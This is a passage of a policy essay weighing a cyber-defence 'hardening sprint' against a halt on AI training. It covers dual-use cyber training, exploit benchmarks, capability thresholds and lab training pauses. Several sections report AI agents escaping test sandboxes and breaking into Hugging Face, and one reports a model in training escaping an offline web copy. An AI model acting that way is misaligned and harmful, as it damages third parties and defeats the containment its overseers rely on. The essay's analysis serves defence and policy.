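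Some training might continue despite the halt. Slower developers could legally catch up, and a government might secretly train a stronger model. Someone could also train an open-weight model a little more on examples of successful attacks, which might make it better at hacking than any existing model, even if it were worse than the best models at most other things. This takes far less computing than training a model from scratch, so inspectors would find it harder to notice. Whoever writes the halt's terms would have to decide whether such a model counts as more capable than existing ones.

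Defenders would get most of these improvements too, and they can share their results openly and hire companies such as AISLE. An attacker who builds a better harness in secret has an advantage only until a defender builds one as good and runs it on the same code. After the halt, security would depend on how quickly defenders do this. For curl it happens quickly, because so many people want to search it for vulnerabilities, but a water company's control software may get no such attention until somebody attacks it.

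Without a halt, attackers would get all of this and better models as well, so the halt would slow them down even if it did not hold them at today's level. Judging by Firefox, a new model can expose hundreds of flaws at once. New harnesses have so far exposed dozens in curl, but the two numbers are not really comparable because curl is much smaller and other tools had already searched it.

### Attacks that need no software flaw

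Criminals often get in with a stolen password or by deceiving an employee, and patching software prevents neither. Anthropic describes an attempt to steal $1.5 million from a customer of one of its partner banks. The attacker got into the customer's email account and made fake phone calls to set up a wire transfer. This didn't require a flaw in the bank's software. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect the fraud and stop the payment.

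A halt leaves attackers with models that can already write convincing messages in any language and do a lot once inside a network. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. A simulation may be easier to attack than a real company with alert staff, but attackers with such a model would need less skill to turn one stolen password into control of a whole network.

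The standard defences are old and fairly cheap. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed logs that help staff notice intruders. These measures help even when a patch is late, and they keep working when better tools for finding flaws appear. A sprint that funded only finding and fixing flaws would leave them out, so the plan should include them from the start, particularly for hospitals and local utilities that can't patch quickly.

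### Whether weak AI can fix the deep problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raise a much more basic objection to hardening in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the danger of AI that is smarter than people. Under the heading *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they argue that existing AI might patch many superficial problems, but that the world's security problems are deep. For example, foreign spies can listen to American officials' calls because the US telephone network is easy to hack, and regulators have struggled to fix this. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI able to rebuild the whole internet so well that a superintelligence could find no gap would "almost surely be dangerous in its own right".

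According to the supplement, even a perfectly secure internet would not be enough to stop a superintelligence, so the only realistic time to stop one is before anyone creates it. A superintelligence could still found a religion, buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory, or do something nobody has thought of.

Supporters of the combined plan can accept nearly all of this. The halt is meant to keep anyone from building a superintelligent adversary, so hardened software would have to withstand only existing models and the people who use them. That standard is much easier to meet, and the supplement's argument about superintelligence doesn't show that it is out of reach. But this reply makes the plan depend heavily on the halt. If a secret project builds stronger AI, or governments end the halt before anyone knows how to make such AI safe, patched software will provide little protection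 against it.

The point about depth is a problem for hardening even without a superintelligence. The spies who listen to American officials are human and would still be there after the halt. Stenberg says that AI tools find new instances of familiar mistakes in curl but have never reported a new kind of flaw. A sprint that relied on such tools would fix many small errors but could leave a badly designed network unchanged.

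However, the supplement leaves out a middle option, in which programmers make deep changes themselves and today's AI does much of the routine work. Google's move to Rust in Android was a deep change made by programmers, and it began before any of these models existed. Replacing an insecure telephone network doesn't require a dangerously capable AI either. It is expensive and slow mostly because many companies have to agree on a new design and pay for it.

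### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, is much more hopeful, calling the "endgame" of cybersecurity very favourable to defence. Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI soon arrives and may kill everyone. He thinks attackers will have a temporary advantage if they alone have the best tool for finding flaws. But if everyone can use such tools, he expects developers to run them on all new code and remove the flaws before release. Developers could also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

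Buterin expects two kinds of flaw to survive. Some arise because people's intentions are complicated, and the hard part is working out what the program should do. Others will remain in code that isn't critical to security, because companies will prefer more features to fewer mistakes. He argues that neither kind matters much to whether an attacker can take over a system that keeps people alive.

The evidence from curl suggests that the first kind is larger than he implies. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl's maintainers confirmed in 2026, a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14. Many of the others concern what curl should do in unusual situations, such as whether to send a saved password to a different server after a redirect. A proof can show that the code follows a rule, but somebody has to think of the rule first. Stenberg writes that curl's options can be combined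 in an almost infinite number of ways, and not all of them are clearly documented.

Buterin's optimism also does not fully apply to a halt, because his argument accepts the scenario's assumption that AI becomes enormously capable and gives defenders the same powers. Under a halt, defenders would have only the models of 2026. He admits that he is more optimistic than many experts, and part of his evidence is a trend in bug rates that he got from an AI research tool. But he also wants superintelligence to come later, because more time to prepare lowers the risk, and he suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware as the least intrusive way to slow it down. He objects to one developer getting far ahead while everyone else goes without advanced AI. A halt would meet much of that objection if it let all defenders use the best existing models, but not if it tightly restricted access.

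The models of 2026 could still do some of what he describes if the critical part of a system were small. Proving things about a few thousand lines that check passwords or open a valve is a much smaller task than proving things about all of curl. Maintainers can also shrink their programs, which leaves less code for anyone to search. In April 2026 curl dropped RTMP, an old protocol for streaming video, and switched off two old Microsoft features, SMB and NTLM, unless a user asks for them. Its maintainers plan to remove both completely.

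## Whether the sprint speeds up the capability the halt targets

A sprint needs the best models available, and the companies that supply them are also training better ones. If taking part in the sprint helps with that training, models will trigger the halt sooner and maintainers will have less time for repairs. The size of this effect depends largely on whether the sprint only uses finished models or also leads developers to train new ones, and on whether training a model for defence makes it better at attack.

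### Using a model and training one

When a maintainer uses a model to search for flaws, the model's parameters do not change, so it gets no better at hacking however many searches it runs. Only training, which changes the parameters, directly raises what a model can do.

A sprint that pays for more attempts will find more flaws without producing a more capable model. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to reproduce known flaws in open-source programs from a short description. It reproduced 28.9 per cent of them on a budget of $2 per flaw, and 66.7 per cent with thirty attempts, which cost about $45.

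Some training mostly changes which requests a model refuses. In May 2026 OpenAI gave some defenders of critical infrastructure a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained the first version mainly to accept more security work, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. A developer can achieve something similar without training by switching off the filters around a model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8 per cent of the flaws in one large test without its filters and 1.0 per cent with them. So a developer can give defenders a far more useful tool, without changing the model, by checking who they are and removing the filters for them.

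But hardening programmes have also included training for greater cyber skill. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier model for defenders, as a version of GPT-5.4 "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. OpenAI also promises defenders "even more cyber-capable models in the future". The premise that the sprint does not build the capability holds for a maintainer who runs an existing model, but not for a programme that includes models like GPT-5.4-Cyber.

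### Training for defence alone

The sprint could safely include training if developers knew how to make a model better at defence and no better at attack. Anthropic tried this with Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025. A small research team trained the model to find flaws in code, patch them and test simulated networks for weaknesses. The team avoided training that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

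Sonnet 4.5 improved at many kinds of security tasks. On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking contests, it solved 76.5 per cent with ten attempts at each problem, compared with 35.9 per cent for Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt per problem than the larger Opus 4.1 did with ten. The defensive training doesn't account for all of the improvement, because Sonnet 4.5 was also a better model in general. Still, CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Anthropic acknowledged the new skills could be dual-use.

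Patching, the most clearly defensive of these skills, was also the least developed. Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 repair known flaws and used Claude to compare the patches with those written by human programmers. Claude graded 15 per cent as equivalent, which probably understates the model's ability, because a flaw often has more than one correct fix. Training in patching looks like the safest kind for a sprint to encourage, and it would also help with a step that delays repairs. But fixing a flaw requires understanding it, and that understanding is useful to an attacker.

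OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) concedes that attack and defence often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. OpenAI and Anthropic also draw the line between the two in different places. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to analyse compiled software (programs in the form a computer runs, without the source code that people wrote) because defenders need to examine suspicious programs. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, lets everyone search source code for flaws but blocks searches of compiled software unless the user has special permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 explains that attackers more commonly use such searches. Both companies have a point, and a rule that allowed only "defensive" training would leave each developer to decide what counted as defensive.

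Anthropic tried a different approach with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released shortly after announcing Mythos Preview. During training, the company told ITPro, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The attempt may have had some effect. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's documentation, Zvi Mowshowitz judges the model more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about the same at cyber tasks. If general progress normally improves hacking skill, something seems to have held that skill back, but this is only one comparison between two models.

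Whatever the effect was, it did not last into the next version, Opus 4.8. Anthropic tests its models by giving them crashes found in an old version of Firefox and asking them to build a working exploit, with some of the browser's defences removed. It reports that Opus 4.7 succeeded in 1.2 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent.

### Hacking skill as a by-product of general progress

Opus 5 is the best evidence on whether a developer can avoid building cyber capability by not training for it. Anthropic writes that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and attributes any cyber skill the model has to general improvement. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic took the same approach with Opus 4.8. The table compares both models with Anthropic's two Mythos models, all with filters off.

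| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Of about 830 such targets, complete exploits | 0 | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox attempts that ended in a working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Average steps completed towards an exploit in ExploitBench, out of 16 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 |

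ExploitBench uses 41 flaws, since patched, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits in 410 attempts, while Opus 5 produced 99 and Mythos 5 produced 132 in the same number. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview fewer attempts, so Opus 5's small lead over it in the last row means little. The number of attempts can't explain the much larger gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, since it was the same for both.

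In simulated network attacks, however, the UK's AI Security Institute found that an early version of Opus 5 performed similarly to both Mythos models. That version completed an attack on a simulated company network in eight out of ten attempts.

Opus 5 lags behind in building exploits. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks this is partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training, but he also describes the Mythos models as bigger, which could account for some of the difference. If he is right about the training, a developer can partly hold back a model's skill at exploiting flaws while its skill at finding them keeps improving. This would suit defenders, who mostly want a model to find flaws. It would hinder attackers but not stop them, because a skilled person can build an exploit for a flaw that a model has found.

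"Not deliberately trained" also doesn't rule out accidental training. Opus 5's training data included public web pages, up to May 2026, and material generated by other models. By then the web contained many reports and patches from AI searches for flaws. Some of the model's skill may have come from these, or indirectly from stronger models, and the test results can't separate that from general progress in coding.

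The source of Mythos Preview's hacking skill is less clear. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its models' ability to find and exploit flaws had until then been a by-product of building generally useful assistants. Mythos Preview fits this pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports large gains on many different tests, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay in a forecasting newsletter, argues that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in general capability in two months. But training the model on everything, including cyber tasks, would also produce broad gains, so these gains don't establish that its hacking skill was a by-product.

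Hacking skill seems to come mostly from general skill at coding and at carrying out long tasks, though specialised training adds something, especially for exploits. OpenAI apparently expects this to continue, since it says its future models will "rapidly exceed even the best purpose-built models of today".

If so, cancelling the sprint would not keep the dangerous capability from arriving. Companies want models that write good software for many commercial reasons, and a model that can write code well can also find where it fails. Critics would have to show that the sprint makes the capability arrive considerably sooner, which is harder than showing that the work is dual-use.

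A halt limited to cyber training would therefore miss much of the problem. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have trained Opus 5 exactly as it did, and Opus 5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview in a simulated attack on a company. The halt would have to cover the training of more capable general models, as the plan proposes. That would give up far more, because it would also stop progress in uses unrelated to hacking.

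If hacking skill came mostly from specialised training, the sprint's data would be dangerous, but a narrow and fairly cheap halt would work. If it comes mostly from general progress, the sprint's data matter less, but only a broad halt will work. In that case, the sprint may affect training mainly through the money it brings in.

### How the sprint could help developers indirectly

#### Records of flaws and fixes

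Repairing a flaw leaves a record that includes the faulty code, an input that triggers the fault, an expert's verdict and a patch. AI developers can turn this record into a training exercise, because a computer can often check whether a model has found or removed the flaw. They already turn such records into tests. The crashes in Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, come from the company's own search for flaws in the browser with Opus 4.6, so a hardening project has supplied material for measuring how well later models attack.

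However, developers had plenty of training material before any sprint. Anthropic has sent open-source maintainers only about one report for every twenty flaws added to the public catalogue in 2026. A developer that wants more can plant flaws in working programs, as DARPA's organisers did for their contest. The sprint's private records may be useful out of proportion to their number, because they include the models' false alarms and the experts' reasons for rejecting them. A model could learn from these to check its own work, which would save maintainers a lot of time. Attackers would benefit less, since they can test an exploit by running it.

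#### Harnesses

Defenders publish many of the harnesses they build. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme at the Aspen Institute, lists several examples, including VulnHunter from the bank Capital One. It also reports that the security researcher Niels Provos used a harness with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce some of the flaws found by Mythos Preview, a stronger model. A published harness can therefore give attackers with an ordinary model some of the abilities of a restricted one.

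Better harnesses speed up the capability without any training. OpenAI has seen harnesses get more and more out of existing models by using more computing time, and concludes that safeguards cannot wait for a single future threshold. Whether a better harness brings the trigger closer depends on how the testers measure capability. If they test each model with the best harness they can find, an improvement in harnesses could set off the halt without a new model. Testing this way would be reasonable if the aim is to measure what attackers can do.

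Better harnesses also come from companies, which build similar software to help models write ordinary code, and from attackers, who build their own. I still expect the sprint to speed up cyber capability more through harnesses than through its records, because it pays many skilled people to work on the same problem and encourages them to share the results.

#### Benchmarks

ExploitBench and the larger ExploitGym are benchmarks, standard sets of test problems that let people compare models. They measure how well models turn known flaws into working exploits. ExploitGym has 869 problems taken from real software, including Chrome and Linux. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built it with other universities and with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic supported the development of both benchmarks.

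Benchmarks can speed up progress because developers compete for high scores, and because problems that a computer can mark also make good training exercises. ExploitBench marks each step towards an exploit separately, which gives testers more information. This could also make it more useful for training, because a model could get credit for partial progress without having to find a complete attack by chance.

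The results for Opus 5 count against this worry, since its scores rose steeply even though Anthropic says it did not train the model for cyber tasks. The halt also needs benchmarks, because a measured level of capability triggers it. It is better to keep the problems secret. CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, already uses newly written scenarios that its developers keep private so that models can't learn the answers in advance. Opus 5 solved 33.7 per cent of the portion that Anthropic uses, and Mythos 5 solved 47.0 per cent.

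Testing has its own dangers. While OpenAI was running ExploitGym, its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Better isolation might have prevented that, but secrecy would not have.

#### Money and political support

Defensive work gives AI companies something to sell. Anthropic offers Claude Security to business customers, and OpenAI says its similar product, Codex Security, had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws by April 2026. Revenue from such products can pay for larger models, and investors may value a company more highly if governments and banks depend on it. Because the money can go into general training, it could speed up the capability the halt targets even if the sprint's data turn out to be almost worthless.

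The size of this effect depends on how much the sprint adds to what the companies would earn anyway. They sell models for office work, programming and much else, so defensive products would have to earn a great deal to noticeably change the size of the next model. Free access for maintainers costs a company money in the short run, although it may attract customers later. A political reward, such as the faster data centre approvals Brundage proposes, would help training more directly than income from scans.

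A sprint could also build political support for restraint, since cyber work alarms governments as well as impressing them. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced two bills. Aspen Digital reports that one would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow them or shut them down, and the other would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent, catastrophic risk. Neither bill would halt training, but they suggest that evidence of danger can increase support for restraint, and a well-publicised sprint would produce a lot of it.

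#### Theft and misuse

Every organisation with access to a restricted model is another place someone could steal that access from. Project Glasswing alone includes about 200 organisations, and outsiders have already reached Mythos through a supplier. A thief who gets only an account cannot copy the model's parameters, but can use the model to attack people or collect its answers to train a rival model.

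The first spreads existing capability without raising it. The second helps slower developers catch up, though they were not far behind. The AI Security Institute judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, trailed the leading models by four to seven months. A leak from the sprint might save a rival part of that time. It would do less to help anyone surpass the leader, which is what the trigger measures.

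Aspen Digital argues for wider access anyway, saying that restrictions achieve less as open-weight models improve. Hugging Face's experience supports this. Restricting access did not stop the break-in there, which came from a laboratory's own test. When Hugging Face's staff investigated, the filters on commercial models blocked their requests, so they had to use GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

Even so, a sprint can widen access without giving everyone an unfiltered model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards against dangerous biology and cyber work, while Mythos 5.1 has different ones. Most maintainers could start with a filtered model that still searches source code, such as Opus 5, and apply for more access only when they need to confirm that a flaw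 is exploitable.

### How much sooner the trigger would come

Even if some of these channels exist, they don't count against the sprint unless models reach the trigger earlier with it than they would have without it.

Suppose that without a sprint the trigger would come after *T* months, and that the sprint speeds up progress towards it by a fraction *f*. The trigger then comes after *T*/(1 + *f*) months. If *T* is 12 and *f* is 5 per cent, defenders lose about 17 days. They lose 2.4 months if *f* is 25 per cent, and four months if it is 50 per cent.

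The sprint also speeds up repairs. If it makes them *k* times as fast, it multiplies the repair work finished before the trigger by *k*/(1 + *f*), so it helps whenever *k* is greater than 1 + *f*. If a sprint achieved the fourfold speed-up that open-source maintainers need to clear Anthropic's reports within a year, and *f* were 25 per cent, they would finish 3.2 times as much before the trigger as they would without the sprint. At that speed-up, the sprint would help them at any value of *f* below 300 per cent.

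Hospitals differ because they install updates slowly, and finding more flaws doesn't speed that up. For them, *k* stays close to 1 unless the sprint also pays for installation, and an earlier trigger could leave them worse off. This is another reason to spend a good part of the money on administrators.

Acceleration also does much less harm if the halt follows. The halt begins at the same level of capability whether models reach it in March or in June, so an earlier date leaves less time to prepare but does not make the models that exist after the halt more dangerous. If no halt comes, every later model may arrive earlier too, including ones far more capable than those that would have triggered the halt. The more someone doubts that governments will act, the more they should therefore worry about *f*.

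The developers' published results do not give a value for *f*, because they compare successive models, which differ in size, data and training methods as well as in anything a sprint contributed. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 shows how fast hacking skill can grow without deliberate cyber training, but not how much more slowly it would have grown without Project Glasswing.

A crude comparison of two Anthropic models gives some idea of how much specialised training speeds up the capability. Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and for Opus 5, which had no such training, on 24 July. Opus 5 had caught up at finding flaws, so even if Mythos Preview owed its whole lead there to specialised training, giving up that training would have delayed the capability by about three and a half months. The delay would have been longer for exploits, where Opus 5 was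 still behind, and might have been longer for finding flaws if Opus 5 learned from the output of stronger models. The sprint supplies only part of the material for specialised training, so its own effect through data is probably smaller, perhaps weeks. That estimate is a guess and leaves out the effect of money.

A developer could measure the effect of the data by training one copy of a model on the sprint's records and another on the same amount of ordinary code, then comparing their scores at finding, exploiting and patching flaws. Dividing the difference in scores by the usual monthly improvement would express the effect in months. The developer should use a small model to avoid creating the capability the halt is meant to prevent, although the result might not carry over to large models. Independent evaluators could repeat the comparison as the sprint's records accumulated.

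### Rules for a sprint that does not train

The simplest rule would limit the sprint to frozen models, those whose training had finished before a fixed date. Defenders could still improve their harnesses, pay for more searches and ask developers to remove filters, because none of these changes the parameters. The rule would exclude any new model like GPT-5.4-Cyber. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, since a developer can state which version it supplies and let an auditor confirm that the file has not changed.

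If the sprint's models are frozen too early, it may miss many flaws. A sprint limited to Opus 4.6 might have missed most of the flaws that Mozilla later repaired with Mythos Preview. The rule keeps the sprint from being a reason to train new models, but if it freezes only the sprint's own models, developers can go on training others, and attackers may eventually have better models than the defenders. The rule would need an exception if a stronger model became widely available before the halt.

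Forbidding developers to train on the sprint's data would hinder defenders much less. There is a partial precedent. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic will use certain information from the release of Fable 5 to deal with malicious activity, "not to train new models". The sprint needs a similar promise because developers have to monitor how people use unfiltered models. OpenAI warns that customers who want it to keep no data may face limits on their access to its more permissive models. The records that help a company catch criminals also show how skilled defenders find flaws, so the company should keep them from the teams that train its models.

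Maintainers publish patches and advisories, and anyone can train on them, so this rule can protect only the data that stays private, such as false alarms, experts' comments and the exploits that confirmed a flaw. That data may well be the most valuable, so the rule is still worth having. The outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could check that the companies obey it.

Restricting the release of harnesses looks less promising. Anthropic at first offered its harness to qualifying security teams on request, but its *Defend at the pace threats now demand* now describes open-source reference tools available to all security teams. Other companies have published theirs, and nobody can take those back. A strict rule would mostly hurt small projects, which can't build a good harness or spend weeks proving they qualify for one. A short delay makes more sense. Whoever builds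 a much better harness could run it on the most important software first, give maintainers time to fix the flaws it finds, and then publish it.

None of these rules addresses the revenue that AI companies would earn from the sprint. Funders could reduce it by paying the companies no more than it costs to run the models and by refusing to offer help with new data centres in return. They could also run some of the searches with open-weight models on their own computers, which would give the leading developers neither revenue nor records. According to Aspen Digital, two security companies found that GLM-5.2 performed well against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in tests of investigating incidents and finding flaws, at half the cost. Open-weight models would miss some flaws that Mythos 5 could find, but they would be a cheap way to start on the many projects that no strong model has searched.

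## When to stop the sprint and start the halt

A sprint with frozen models still has to end at the right time. Halting too early denies defenders the better models that more training would have produced, while a late halt comes after developers have already trained the models it should prevent. The plan relies on a trigger to time the halt, so somebody has to define a level of hacking ability, test for it and act quickly on the result.

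### How companies define a dangerous level

The Frontier Model Forum describes four kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used in training. They are the easiest to measure, but more computation does not always make a model more dangerous. Risk thresholds limit the likelihood or severity of harm, which is what people care about but is very hard to estimate. Capability thresholds specify what a model must be able to do. Outcome thresholds are based on how much a model contributes to a specified harmful event. Most of the Forum's members use capability thresholds for hacking.

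OpenAI has two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large hacking campaigns, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems unaided, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

The word "hardened" ties the Critical level to the state of the world's defences. If the sprint succeeds, a model that could have broken into many systems last year may fail to do so this year and fall short of Critical. That is reasonable if the trigger should reflect actual danger, but it also means that a more successful sprint delays the halt, and developers could keep training stronger models for as long as defences kept pace. Meta's second cyber level directly compares attack with defence, covering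 automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". This is close to what the plan needs, though testers would have to measure the speed of defenders as well as the skill of the model.

All these definitions leave a lot to judgement. Several refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help for an attacker, and the Forum says developers have not agreed on what that means or on how much evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Companies can manage with vague thresholds when the consequence is stronger safeguards, but governments would find it harder to stop AI training worldwide because of a word that two honest testers could interpret differently.

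In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) want quantitative thresholds, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that lead to it. A network for software flaws might link a model's skill at building exploits, the number of attackers who can use it and the speed at which users install patches. New evidence about any of these would change the estimated chance of serious harm. They apply the method to phishing (messages that trick people into giving attackers access) and do not propose a specific threshold, so their work does not yet provide a trigger for a halt.

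A small calculation with invented numbers shows what probabilities would add. Suppose experts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model has the dangerous capability. Their test detects the capability 60 per cent of the time when it is present, and wrongly reports it 5 per cent of the time when it is absent. If the test detects nothing, the remaining chance is

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 15 per cent.

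Training would continue under an agreement that required proof, but would stop under one that started the halt at a 10 per cent chance. The second agreement seems better for a danger that is hard to reverse, but it lets people argue about the starting estimate. A government that wanted to continue could say that the chance was only 5 per cent before the test, in which case the same test result would lower it to 2 per cent.

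### Why a test can register a crossing late

By the time a test shows that a model has passed the trigger, the model already exists, and it may be well above the trigger if the last round of training brought a large improvement. Testing during training helps, but an early version can be a poor guide to a later one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested one version of Claude Mythos Preview and then received a newer one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that only the newer version completed Cooling Tower, one of the institute's simulated attacks, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

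Tests also stop measuring progress once a model can complete their hardest tasks. AISI estimates how long each of its tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the results show that the model is very capable but not how capable. If the trigger for a halt were set at 40-hour tasks, this test couldn't show whether a model had reached it.

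Limits on computing in tests make models look weaker than they are. Attackers can use as much computing as they can afford, but AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. It allows 100 million in its simulated networks and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

OpenAI had some of the same trouble with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test that uses old flaws in Chrome. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did well on that too, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Having seen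 the answers in training would make a model look more dangerous than it is, which could trigger the halt too early. But most of the weaknesses in these tests would delay the trigger.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Gathering the evidence to confirm the level took until 1 September, 25 days later. A trigger could start the halt when a developer can no longer rule out the capability, without waiting for confirmation. This would cause some false alarms, but it would give developers a reason to test thoroughly, because an unclear result could start the halt.

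### How fast models are improving

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026, so it took at most seven months to get from High to Critical. Project Glasswing started on 7 April, 147 days before Astra reached Critical. Two months into the project, Anthropic still knew of patches for only 12 per cent of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend predicted. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a similar study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm. The study tested tasks with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months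 since 2024. The table shows what these rates would mean if they continued.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 8.9 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 14.2 times |

A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. AISI cautions that its trend can't predict when models will reach a particular threshold or how well they would do against real, defended systems. The estimates are still useful for planning a sprint, because even the slowest one implies that models will improve a great deal in the time a hospital takes to install one round of patches.

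### What OpenAI did when Astra reached Critical

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, two days after the company named it Critical. OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model. It limited advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, and trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests where people tried to get round the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

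OpenAI has also paused training twice since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In the first pause, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to isolate its research systems better and monitor more of what its models did. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, and restarted it on 28 August.

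The second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training found a way out of the offline copy of the web that OpenAI had built for it. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own research systems, repaired what they found and resumed training on 1 October. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists sandboxing, alignment, monitoring and blocking safeguards as the company's ways of managing the risk.

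The two pauses, which lasted about two weeks and 11 days, gave OpenAI time to improve its own safeguards. The company did not base their length on how long hospitals or software maintainers needed to patch their systems. The PHP project needed 71 days to release one fix. The second pause did also help outsiders, because OpenAI's agents found zero-days in other people's software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since released one.

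The pauses show that a leading company can stop training at short notice and bear the consequences. They are weak evidence that a trigger would lead to a halt, because OpenAI decided when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has given a reason for slowing down that is much closer to the plan's. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes him as saying that companies may have to pace development to allow "enough time for society to harden", which neither of OpenAI's pauses did.

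### Whether a later trigger could work

Models have already reached OpenAI's Critical level. Supporters of the plan who would use that level as the trigger can either call for a halt now, with most repairs unfinished, or choose a later trigger.

There is a reasonable case for a later trigger, because the danger from a model depends on who can use it, and most people can only use Astra with its safeguards on. If the safeguards hold and nobody steals the model's parameters, maintainers may have some months left to harden their software. But a later trigger has to be something testers can measure, and OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical. ExploitBench can't provide a later trigger either, because Astra has already scored 100 per cent on it.

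One option is to start the halt when a new model finds many serious flaws in software that defenders have already searched during the sprint. Defenders would choose a fixed set of important programs and search them with the best existing models, using several harnesses, until they found few more serious flaws. Testers would then run the new model on the same programs. Mythos Preview would probably have triggered a halt under this rule in 2026, since it led to 271 fixes in Firefox after Opus 4.6 had already searched the browser.

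This test measures what the halt is supposed to prevent, but it has two problems. A new harness can also find flaws that other tools missed, as happened with curl, so testers would have to run the old models in the new harness for a fair comparison. The model would also already exist when it failed the test, so its developer would have to lock it away or delete it, and might dispute the result instead.

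A later trigger also makes the plan somewhat less credible. If governments moved the level once because the repairs weren't ready, developers would expect them to move it again. A new trigger should therefore come with a fixed deadline for starting the halt, even if no model has reached the level by then.

### Developers who are behind

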